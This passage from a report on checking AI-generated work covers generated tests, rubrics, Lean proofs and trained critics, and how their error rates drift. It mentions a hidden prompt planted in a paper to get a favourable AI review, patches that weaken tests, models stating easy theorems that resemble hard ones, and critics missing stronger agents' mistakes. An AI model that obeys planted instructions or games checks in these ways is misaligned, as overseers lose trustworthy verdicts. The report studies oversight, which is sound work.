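A new request usually comes without tests, so the critic or its operator has to build a check. The check can be a test, a small program that inspects the output, a rubric (a list of grading criteria) or a formal statement that a proof checker can verify.

In ordinary program verification, a person writes the specification and a machine checks the program against it. Yin (2026) points out in *Grading the Graders* that language models often produce both the work and the specification. The value of a pass therefore depends partly on who decided what to check.

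| Check | Who writes the specification | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Generated test | A model, from the request and sometimes the work itself | The work behaves as the test expects on the inputs tried |
| Learned checking program | A model, guided by outputs already labelled right or wrong | The output has features that separated right from wrong in those examples |
| Rubric | A model, from the request and the surrounding material | Another model judged that the work meets the criteria |
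| Formal proof | Whoever translates the claim into formal language, often a model | The formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms |

None of these passes shows that the specification matches what the requester wanted. A check can also confirm everything in an answer but miss what the answer leaves out. Yin's example is an answer that omits one root of an equation. For instance, substituting x = 3 into x² = 3x confirms that 3 is a solution, but doesn't reveal that 0 is one too.

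### A cascade of generated checks

Guo and colleagues, whose critics did so well with official test results, also built a review system that doesn't need those results. They call it a cascade because each patch goes through a series of stages and stops at the first one that produces a verdict.

1. If the patch changes no code, the cascade rejects it.
2. A static analyser looks for errors such as a name that the code uses but never defines. The cascade rejects the patch if the patch itself caused the error.
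3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the issue and the patch and writes a test, with up to three attempts. The cascade first runs the test on the unrepaired code, and keeps it only if it fails there because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the patched code, rejecting the patch if the test fails and accepting it if the test passes.
4. If no test was usable, Llama 3.1 8B reviews the patch and votes five times. The cascade abstains if the result is uncertain.

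The second stage ignores errors that were there before the patch. Without that exception, the analyser would have rejected two correct patches in the set that Guo and colleagues used to design the system.

The rule in the third stage screens out tests that have nothing to do with the repair. If a test passes on the unrepaired code, a pass on the patched code doesn't show that the patch fixed anything. A test that fails because a software package is missing is equally uninformative, so the cascade discards it too.

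One Django issue illustrates the rule. Django could save some uploaded files so that only their owner could read them, and others so that everyone could. The generated test saved a temporary file and checked that everyone could read it. The test failed on the original code, which let only the owner read the file, and passed on the patched code. The cascade correctly accepted the patch.

A test can satisfy this rule and still check the wrong thing. For another Django issue, the test failed on the old code and passed on the patch, but it covered only part of the required behaviour, and the patch failed the official tests. For a third, the test required more than the issue did, so both the agent's patch and the developers' own fix failed it. A team reviewing new work has no official fix to run the test on, so it couldn't detect an overly strict test that way.

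Since Gemini saw the patch before writing each test, it might have written tests that merely suited the patch. Guo and colleagues looked for tests that passed on the agent's patch but failed on the developers' fix, and found none. Tests written without seeing the patch were worse.

### What the cascade recovered

Guo and colleagues froze the design and ran it once on 121 new patches by GPT-5.4, of which 89 were defective and 32 acceptable. The cascade had a coverage of 0.89, a catch rate of 0.76 and a false rejection rate of 0.66. On 59 submissions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote the tests, the figures were 0.86, 0.80 and 0.67.

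Among the GPT-5.4 patches that the cascade decided, it rejected 82% of the defective ones and 84% of the acceptable ones. A rejection was therefore almost no evidence that a patch was defective, as had been the case when the critics saw only unchecked notes. A third of all the decisions were wrong.

The last stage, Llama 8B, made 19 of the cascade's 21 false rejections. The first three stages settled only 36 patches and left 85 for Llama 8B, which abstained on 13. The published rates imply that 20 of the patches it decided were acceptable and that it accepted only one of them.

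A more cautious team could use only the rejections from the first three stages. By the same arithmetic, it would get 26 rejections, 24 of them right, and would have to review the other 95 patches another way. But about 15 of the 26 were submissions that changed no code, which can be rejected without a model.

During the design work, Guo and colleagues also tried two ways to decide more patches with the generated tests. Rerunning 18 failed tests in more faithful copies of each project's environment produced no additional decisions. Letting the model repair its tests raised the number of patches decided from 13 to only 16 out of 32. The main obstacle was the quality of the tests.

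Letting a critic investigate for itself was not clearly better than using the cascade. GPT-4.1, with tools for reading, searching and running code, decided 55% of a sample of 40 patches and was wrong on 36% of those. On the same 40 patches, the cascade was wrong on 46% of those it decided, but it decided more of them. GPT-4.1 made little use of its tools, averaging less than one command per patch.

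### Why failures were more reliable than passes

Rejecting a patch when the patched code failed a generated test was right 82% of the time, but accepting it when the test passed was right only 30% of the time. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to how little one test covers. A patch is defective if it breaks a single requirement, so one justified failure is enough to reject it, but a patch that passes may still break requirements the test didn't check.

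The mix of patches also matters and accounts for most of the difference here. The published totals imply these counts for the 21 patches that a generated test decided.

| | Test failed | Test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Defective patches | 9 | 7 |
| Acceptable patches | 2 | 3 |

Sixteen of the 21 patches were defective, so rejecting every patch without a test would have been right 76% of the time, and accepting every patch 24% of the time. The test result improved on each figure by only about 6 percentage points.

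If a tenth of the patches were defective and the tests had the same error rates, the asymmetry would reverse. Rejecting a patch that failed would be right only 14% of the time, and accepting one that passed would be right 93% of the time, compared with 90% for accepting every patch. These figures are rough because they are based on 21 patches. But the argument for trusting failures depends on tests seldom failing good work, and here they failed two of the five acceptable patches.

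### Two conditions on evidence

The rule that a test must first fail on the unrepaired code is one case of a broader requirement. In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) argue that evidence must be independent of the work under review and must differ between the candidates the critic is comparing. When there is only one patch, the unrepaired code can serve as the other candidate.

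A critic without independence just rereads the answer and agrees with it. In an extreme case, the work contains instructions to the critic. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with a hidden prompt asking for a favourable review, placed in a figure in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph. Yin adds that another language model's answer isn't independent either, since models share errors.

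The second condition is easier to overlook. Suppose two programs should sort a list of numbers, but one wrongly drops duplicates. A critic that asks whether each program's output is in ascending order will get a correct and well-supported "yes" both times, which doesn't help it choose between them. Asking what each program returns for the list 2, 2, 1 would show which one is wrong.

Aly and colleagues tested a published system called MARCH, which breaks a judgement into small claims and checks each one. They gave it pairs of programs, one correct and one with a subtle bug. For each program, one agent judged whether it was correct, and a second turned that judgement into a list of checkable claims. A third checked the claims by reading the problem and the program, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The system then chose the program that had more of its claims confirmed.

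All the stages ran without reporting an error, but the system usually declared a tie. It asked the same questions about both programs in 76.6% of comparisons, and the checking agent agreed with 80.7% of the claims it saw. On CodeJudgeBench, the larger of the two benchmarks, the system picked the correct program 20.7% of the time, while the same model picked it 73.4% of the time when asked directly which program was right. On easy problems, the system was right 28.7% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the direct question.

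Operators can detect this fault without knowing the right answers, because the system logs its questions. Aly and colleagues added a step that withheld a verdict when the questions about both programs were identical. Accuracy on the remaining comparisons, about half of the total, rose to 36.9%. They don't explain why the step withheld only about half of the verdicts when 76.6% of comparisons had identical questions. The system was still far less accurate than asking the model directly, so breaking a judgement into claims had removed information the model could otherwise use.

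### Checking programs learned from examples

A team that has already labelled some outputs as right or wrong can use those labels to build a check. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had a language model write small Python functions that each test one property of an output. An output passes or fails based on the functions' combined result.

The first drafts were usually poor, so the method searches for better ones:

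1. The model writes several sets of functions, and a program compares their verdicts with the labels.
2. The search picks one set to improve, favouring sets that score well, contain few functions and have had few revisions.
3. The model examines a sample of that set's false acceptances and false rejections and diagnoses what went wrong.
4. In a second call, it writes up to three revised sets, and the cycle repeats for 20 rounds.

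Each final set had one to six functions. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for functions written by GPT-5.4. The labelled outputs came from GPT-4.1, and the last column shows the final functions' scores on outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Task | First draft | After the search | On the other model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
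| Calling functions (ComplexFuncBench) | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |

The last column is probably the best guide to how well such checks would work in practice. The scores after the search come from the best run and were apparently measured on the same labelled outputs that guided the search, so the functions may be partly overfitted to those examples.

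On function calling, the 55-point gain disappeared when the outputs came from the other model. The score was 49.7, the same as before the search, and first drafts by three other models also scored 49.7. This suggests all these functions gave every output the same verdict. Functions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro transferred better, scoring 96.4 on the first model's outputs and 74.3 on the other's.

Giving a model the finished functions as a tool while it worked raised its accuracy by up to 17 percentage points. But the specification still comes from the labels, so somebody must be able to tell right from wrong outputs before the search starts. The method can then apply that knowledge to many more outputs. A wrong answer can also pass if it has all the features that the functions look for.

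### Rubrics tied to the material

A rubric needs neither labels nor a working test environment. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore a project's code and write criteria for a given issue, without seeing the official tests or fix. The criteria covered four areas:

- whether the patch edits the right places and no more
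- whether it does what the issue requires
- whether it avoids cheating, such as weakening the tests
- whether it should run as intended

Each criterion had a weight *w* from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then read a patch and marked each criterion as met (*s* = 1) or not met (*s* = 0), without running any code. The patch's score was

Σws / Σw.

If a patch meets two criteria of weight 3 and fails one of weight 2, it scores 6/8, or 0.75.

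Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores to choose among 16 patches for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two models wrote the patches, and the table shows the percentage of issues solved.

| Way of choosing | Patches by Qwen3 32B | Patches by Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Generated tests | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Model's direct score for each patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
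| Rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubrics closed more than half of the gap between random and perfect choice, while the generated tests closed less than 40%. Writing a rubric and marking 16 patches cost about $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for the tests. A test has to run in the project's environment and give different results for good and bad patches, whereas a rubric can give partial credit.

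Access to the project's code made the criteria more specific. For one issue, a rubric written from the description alone included a criterion about targeting the code that handles "relational operators". The rubric written after exploring the code named the method the patch should add and the class it belonged in. Without access to the code, results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3 32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3 Coder.

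Specific criteria are easier to mark against but can penalise a correct patch that solves the problem differently, much as the Pylint test did by importing a function the task never mentioned. The developers' own fixes averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet's rubrics. They lost marks particularly where the criteria specified the location or extent of the edit.

Rubrics also found problems that the official tests missed. In one case, Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, crashed when users saved certain figures, because a function didn't receive the object that does the drawing. A patch made the function return an empty box whenever that object was missing. The patch stopped the crash and passed the official tests, but it didn't supply the missing object and scored low on the rubric.

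Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the rubrics' objections to patches that had passed the tests. It classified 54% as useful, typically because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or inconsistent with the task. The split is only a rough guide because no person made the classifications. Still, rejecting every patch with a low rubric score would evidently discard some good ones.

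GPT-5's marking was at least consistent. On a sample of 100 of Sonnet's criteria, it gave the same mark in all five repetitions 98% of the time. A rubric therefore moves most of the uncertainty from marking patches to writing the criteria, which a person can inspect before any patch is judged.

### Mathematics and proof checkers

Formal proof gives the strongest assurance of any check described here. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, definitions, theorems and proofs are all computer code. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking is mechanical even when finding the proof takes great ingenuity, so people can rely on the kernel to check a proof written by a model without having to trust the model.

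In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch also reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected statements.

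About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog for mathematicians. This is weak statistical evidence for formalisation, because all three withdrawals go back to one error, which was slightly more likely by chance to fall among the papers without code. The better reason to trust the formalised results is that Lean's kernel would not accept a step that depended on the wrong sign.

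Lean code attached to a paper doesn't always cover the paper's main result. Xena counted 290 results with code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the full result. OpenAI described the files only as code that accompanied the papers and did not claim that they covered the main results. A critic that assumed Lean had checked the main theorem whenever a paper came with Lean code would have been wrong in these roughly 38 cases.

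Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled. A careful reader should also list the axioms a proof uses, because a proof that adds its own conclusion as an axiom will compile too.

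### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A proof checker can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended claim. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Xena gives a plausible Lean version that covers all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and every *n* of at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

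A mathematician who knows Lean would spot that mistake in two lines of code, but many statements depend on far more code. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard mathematics library, which experts check by hand. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones.

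He regards the proof as the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. A mistake in one of the definitions could easily make the list of groups wrong, and then no proof would exist. The false version of Fermat's theorem would fail the same way as soon as someone tried to prove it.

This reasoning works only for mistakes that make a statement false, but other mistakes make the statement too easy to prove. Suppose a definition accidentally requires a number to be both even and odd. No such number exists, so every claim about "all such numbers" is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, it may produce an easy theorem that resembles the hard one. Someone who understands the original claim therefore needs to read the definitions, and can test them on simple examples with known answers.

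The same division appears when a critic checks ordinary reasoning by translating it into formal logic. Yin describes Safe, a system that turns each step of a model's answer into a Lean statement and tries to prove it. Lean's kernel can confirm every step, but a language model wrote the statements, which determine the cases covered. Every step can be valid even if the answer overlooks a case.

Outside mathematics, the premises also need checking. A doctor's guideline might say that a patient with two particular symptoms should have a certain test. A program can confirm that the recommendation follows, but not that the patient has those symptoms. Yin concludes that for open-ended factual questions, such as a diagnosis, a check can at best compare particular claims with outside evidence, and can't guarantee that nothing important is missing.

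## Carrying a critic from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

A critic can learn from work that a test suite or answer key has already marked, then judge work that has neither. This works only if the critic can still tell sound work from faulty work well, and if its measured error rates hold on the new work. Its operator needs evidence of both, because a critic may still rank patches well in a new project while rejecting twice as many good ones as before.

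### Training on executed labels

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained such a critic for coding agents. They let agents attempt issues from several public collections, ran the official tests on each attempt, and used the result as its label. They then trained a 30B model to read the full record of an attempt and answer yes or no. The critic's score is

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)),

which lies between 0 and 1. Once trained, the critic needs only the record and runs no code, like the reading model in R2E-Gym.

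Shum and colleagues had the critic pick the best of 32 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. This raised the share of issues solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max. But critics trained on fewer than 5,000 records could do worse as the number of attempts grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong patch that the critic scores far too high.

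A critic that was good at selection was not necessarily good for training. Two early versions improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but when Shum and colleagues used their scores as rewards, one produced steady progress and the other made training collapse. Training uses the score of every attempt, not just which attempt scores highest. The version that produced steady progress separated right attempts from wrong ones more reliably, with an AUC 0.095 higher. It was also about three times better calibrated, meaning that its scores were closer to the real chance of success.

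The final critic worked best as a reward when combined with the tests. An agent trained on both solved 54.8% of issues, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. Training on the critic's score alone led to faster progress at first but weaker results later.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, wanted to avoid setting up a working copy of every project, which running tests requires. Their critic receives the issue, the patch and a reference patch, and works in three steps:

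1. It writes two to four questions, such as where in the code the fix should take effect.
2. For each question, a copy of the model searches the project's files and reports what it finds.
3. The critic reads the answers and gives a verdict.

To train the critic, Zeng and colleagues had a larger model follow the same steps on attempts at 3,700 issues with known test results. They kept only the runs whose verdict matched the tests and trained a 9B model to imitate them. The critic had an AUC of 0.810 on attempts from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.759 for GPT-5.4 without special training. It scored 0.783 with no questions, so the search accounts for about half of its lead over GPT-5.4.

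In one case, the reference patch for a colour problem in Matplotlib introduced a helper variable, while another patch fixed the problem with a one-line condition. This second patch passed the tests. An older critic scored it 0.035 out of 1, but the new critic found that it covered both axes of the chart and scored it 0.996.

Zeng and colleagues also compared rewards from the critic with rewards from real tests. The table shows the percentage of issues the trained agent solved on three benchmarks.

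| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Critic | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The critic did almost as well as the tests, but the tests added at most 3.6 points, so this isn't a demanding comparison. The critic avoids running code, but it still needs a reference patch, which a new issue doesn't have.

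Both critics were trained on test results and evaluated on more issues of the same kind, again with labels from tests. If the tests wrongly pass a certain kind of patch, a critic trained on them can learn to accept it, and an evaluation based on similar tests won't reveal the mistake.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

An earlier OpenAI project got its labels without running tests. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as a reviewer would. Because the programmers knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. They ranked several critiques of each program, and a reward model was trained to predict the rankings. The team then trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that the reward model rated highly.

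One task was to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT's critique was that files in a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than programmers from the same pool, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review. For bugs that ChatGPT made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

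However, CriticGPT also invented problems, and critiques that raised more points contained more real bugs and more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of points raised.

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which find more problems but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would be best for training. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's drafts were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented problems.

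"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also tests CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT raised a problem, a reviewer read the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who rated "flawless" answers without a critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of them.

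The result suggests that some of the skill carried over from code. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and the critique may have swayed the reviewers. Nobody counted the flaws that CriticGPT missed, so its catch rate outside code is unknown.

### From benchmarks to real users

The clearest case of a critic failing to transfer comes from coding agents in real use. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands, a coding agent. They split these into about 152,000 pieces of work, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent reported that it was finished. For some pieces, they could see whether the project had merged the change and how many of the agent's lines of code remained in the final version.

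A critic trained only on benchmark attempts had an AUC of 0.48 for predicting merges and 0.45 for predicting survival, slightly worse than guessing. The best critics trained on real conversations reached 0.64 and 0.69.

But the benchmark-trained critic also did poorly on benchmark tasks. On 148 SWE-bench issues with both good and bad attempts, it picked a successful attempt out of eight 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. It was trained on 4,238 records, which Shum and colleagues found too few for reliable selection. Whether code survives also differs from whether it is correct, since users drop good code when their plans change. The failure therefore reflects a weak critic as well as a new kind of work and a new standard of success.

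Wang and colleagues got better results by giving the critic more to predict. They had OpenAI's o3 model mark 24 features of each piece of work, such as skipped tests or a user asking to undo a change. A critic trained to predict both these features and survival picked a successful attempt 73.8% of the time.

The additional features also made the critic's performance depend less on which model it was judging. When choosing among four attempts, a critic trained on survival alone beat random choice by 7.0 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts but did 8.1 points worse than random choice on Claude Opus 4.5's. With the features, it beat random choice by 3.9 points on Sonnet's attempts and 2.6 points on Opus's. But when Zeng and colleagues tested the OpenHands critic on their own set of attempts, its AUC was 0.486 on SWE-bench Verified, so the improvement may not extend to other agents.

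### Other subjects and open-ended work

A critic trained on one checkable subject usually helps a little on another. *RefCritic* (2025) describes a critic trained on mathematics and tested on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A 14B model solved 54.1% of the problems with this critic, 52.4% with the untrained model as critic, and 51.0% with no critic. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a critic trained only on Python helped two agents each solve about six more of 300 tasks in nine other programming languages.

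Some mistakes are common to many subjects. *CritICL* (2026) tested whether descriptions of models' typical mistakes on science questions would help with mathematics. The average score with these descriptions was 58.4, slightly below the 59.7 with descriptions of mathematical mistakes. This is probably because skipped steps and missing constraints occur in both subjects, while confusion about a scientific concept doesn't.

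Open-ended tasks have no ground-truth check, so the critic's training signal has to come from another source. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained a critic of summaries on a reward model's scores, and the revised summaries scored 20.81 instead of 19.69. But a reward model also supplied the final scores, so the gain doesn't establish that readers would prefer the new summaries.

*RLVP* (2026) reports a more serious failure. A model acted as a critic, judging whether it had itself broken a rule that a program could also check. The critic caught every violation, but training on its verdicts had no effect, while training on the program's verdicts worked in every run. The paper attributes this to the critic's false alarm rate of about 6%. When the violation concerned what the user intended, which no program could check, the critic was useful for finding violations in finished records, but training on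 its verdicts collapsed.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares rewards for training models in general. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with checked answers. Rewards from checked answers also improved performance on open-ended tasks, but those gains soon levelled off, whatever prompts the researchers used. Although the experiments covered small models and single replies, they give little reason to expect that training on checkable work alone will teach a model to judge open-ended work well.

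### Critics of written proofs

Proofs in ordinary language are a useful test of transfer because experts can label them, even though no program can check them directly. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a 30B critic on about 3,000 human-graded proofs. They tested it on proofs from recent competitions and on solutions to hard problems with numerical answers. Half of those solutions had the right answer.

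| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs that were correct | 23% | 54% |
| Accepted solutions with the right answer | 60% | 63% |
| Right-answer solutions that it accepted | 67% | 17% |
| Wrong-answer solutions that it accepted | 44% | 10% |

The last row follows from the two above it. On the competition proofs, the critic seems far better after training. On the numerical problems, it rejected far more solutions, both right and wrong, so its acceptance of a solution was hardly better evidence of correctness than before. Some of the new rejections may be fair, since bad reasoning can reach a right answer. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the critic mainly learned to notice poor style, such as missing justifications.

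A critic can score well on some data by using such shortcuts. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that marked a proof wrong if the problem contained the word "triangle". It marked the remaining proofs right if they contained a line of three dashes and wrong if they didn't. On one widely used set of proofs, this rule was correct 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The models that wrote those proofs were bad at geometry, and the best of them often separated sections with dashes.

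Training on more varied proofs improved a critic's accuracy on other collections. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used proofs that several models wrote in response to several kinds of prompt. The accuracy of their 8B critic rose from 70.8% to 75.7% on one outside collection and from 59.3% to 67.5% on another. All the problems were competition-style. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on the first collection, at 82.7%, without special training.

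In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had 20 models grade the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. No model agreed with the experts' grades as closely as two experts agreed with each other.

A critic can come closer to expert judgement when it has a reference solution and a marking scheme, but a new research problem has neither. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader with both, whose grades differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. When the grader chose the best of 16 proofs, its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a simple yes-or-no critic and 4.62 for humans.

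Test sets for research mathematics are still tiny. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) introduces one with 16 proofs, of which 13 contain a total of 24 known errors and 3 are correct. The set can be used to measure how many errors a critic finds, but three correct proofs are too few to measure how often it rejects good ones. A critic that wrongly rejects 30% of correct proofs would still accept all three about a third of the time.

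### Estimating how much work is defective

The correction given earlier for a test suite's pass rate also works for a critic. If the critic flags a share *q* of some unmarked work, and has catch rate *c* and false rejection rate *r*, the share that is really defective is

π = (q − r) / (c − r).

Suppose a critic flags 30% of all pieces (q = 0.30), catches 80% of defective ones (c = 0.80) and wrongly flags 20% of good ones (r = 0.20). The estimated defect rate is then (q − r)/(c − r) = 0.10/0.60, or about 17%. Out of 1,000 pieces, about 167 are defective. The critic flags about 133 of those and about 167 good ones, 300 in total.

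If the operator measured *r* on old tasks and it is really 0.28 on the new ones, with *c* unchanged, the defect rate is 0.02/0.52, or about 4%. The 8-point error in the false rejection rate made the estimated defect rate four times too high. If *r* were 0.32, the formula would give a negative share, which is at least a sign that something is wrong. The closer *c* and *r* are, the more the formula magnifies any error in them.

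### Where the error rates can come from

Testers can estimate *c* by planting faults on purpose. They can easily produce these seeded faults in large numbers, and they know where each one is. But seeded faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, because a tester usually changes one place in otherwise sound work, whereas a natural fault may come from misreading the whole request. If the critic catches 80% of seeded faults but only 50% of natural ones, the true share of defective work in the example with r = 0.20 is 33%, not 17%.

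Planted bugs can also be harder to spot than natural ones, as they were for people in the CriticGPT project. But people had already caught every natural bug in that comparison, so it can't show how planted bugs differ from natural bugs that nobody has noticed, which are the ones a critic most needs to find.

A planted fault may also be more or less serious than intended. Ospanov and colleagues had a model insert errors meant to lower a proof's grade by a set number of points, and two experts regraded 50 of the altered proofs. The experts' grades were within one point of the intended grade in 83% of cases and more than two points away in 10%. Planted faults also can't be used to estimate *r*, because that requires work known to be good.

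Expert judgement of a random sample covers both natural faults and good work, but it estimates *c* imprecisely when defects are rare. Suppose experts find 10 defective pieces in a sample of 200, and the critic had flagged 8 of those 10 and 38 of the 190 good ones. The 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 26% for *r*, but 49% to 94% for *c*. The sample can therefore supply *r* and a rough check on the value of *c* obtained from seeded faults.

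Experts make mistakes too. If 5% of the work is defective, and an expert passes 5% of the defective pieces and rejects 5% of the sound ones, the expert will mark 9.5% of the work as defective, nearly twice the true share. Ospanov and colleagues' two experts gave the same grade to only 58% of the human-made solutions, though their grades were within one point of each other on 85%.

Yang and colleagues had experts check small samples from a large set of machine-labelled proofs. Three models judged each proof a total of five times, and the researchers kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. Experts then checked samples from each batch, where a batch was one combination of problem source, prompt and model. If the experts disagreed with the models too often, the researchers discarded the whole batch. Of 30 batches, 12 failed, and in the others the experts agreed with 94.3% of the labels. The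 checking took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for marking every proof. The 94.3% doesn't apply to proofs on which the models disagreed, which were probably harder.

Some faults come to light only after people use the work. These are natural faults, and their number sets a lower limit on how many the critic missed. But they appear late and unevenly. Wang and colleagues could trace code survival for only 4% of the work in their data, and merges for 6%. A fault in a rarely used feature may never surface, and a merged change may have worked only because a person fixed it first. By the time enough faults have appeared, the team may have replaced the agent that made them.

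### When the judged system changes

Even on the same tasks, a critic's error rates can change when a new system does the work. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* measures this with patches from 35 configurations of one coding agent, most of them using different models. Three critics read each patch for 250 SWE-bench issues, and the official tests supplied the labels. GPT-6 Sol's median false acceptance rate was 40%, but the rate ranged from 2% to 69% across configurations. GPT-5 mini's ranged from 9.5% to 90%.

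When compared on the same issues, the critics accepted wrong patches 21 to 26 percentage points more often if the patches came from the stronger half of the agents. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but that increase was smaller. The same pattern appeared with eight configurations of OpenHands on the same issues.

Faulty tests could explain this if they failed more good patches from strong agents than from weak ones. GPT-5.5 reviewed 175 patches that failed the tests but that most critics accepted. It disputed 23% of the test results, and did so no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. No person has checked these labels, and the study doesn't establish why stronger agents' mistakes are harder to catch.

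This variation undermines the correction formula. For 20 pairs of older and newer agents, such as successive releases of a model, the study compared each critic's estimate of the improvement with the test results. Estimates from the raw verdicts were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Correcting the newer agent's score with error rates measured on the older one raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 estimates worse.

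Much of the added error comes from dividing by c − r in the formula. If a change in the critic's behaviour shifts the share it flags by δ, the estimate of π shifts by δ / (c − r). For these critics, c − r was typically between 0.19 and 0.38, so a shift of 5 percentage points became an error of 13 to 26 points. Sampling noise grows by the same factor. In simulations where the critics' error rates didn't depend on the agent, the correction still multiplied the average error by 1.7, instead of 5.2.

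A change in agents' habits can affect a critic in the same way as a change in their quality. On a set of customer-service tasks for a shop, GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although a check of the final database put GPT-4o 9.0 points behind. The shop's policy told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The critic enforced the rule and the database check did not cover it, so which of them was wrong depends on whether the rule matters to the shop.

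Patterns in a critic's errors don't always hold from one kind of task to another. When other agents had solved the same task, critics accepted failed attempts more often on web-browsing tasks but less often on SWE-bench.

Rechecking a critic on a fixed set of old, marked outputs can show that the critic has changed, but not that new outputs are misleading it. The study recommends drawing a random sample of current tasks and getting trustworthy labels for both versions' work on each. With 80 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two coding agents was 14.9 points wide using the test results alone. Adding the critic's verdicts on all the other tasks narrowed it only to 14.2 points.

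## Arranging oversight when nothing can be executed

Measuring a critic's error rates on current work requires trustworthy labels. Official tests can often supply these labels for code, but no test suite exists for a research conclusion, a policy analysis or a medical opinion. People and programs can still check parts of such work, so the first step is to separate those parts from the rest.

### Sorting a report's claims

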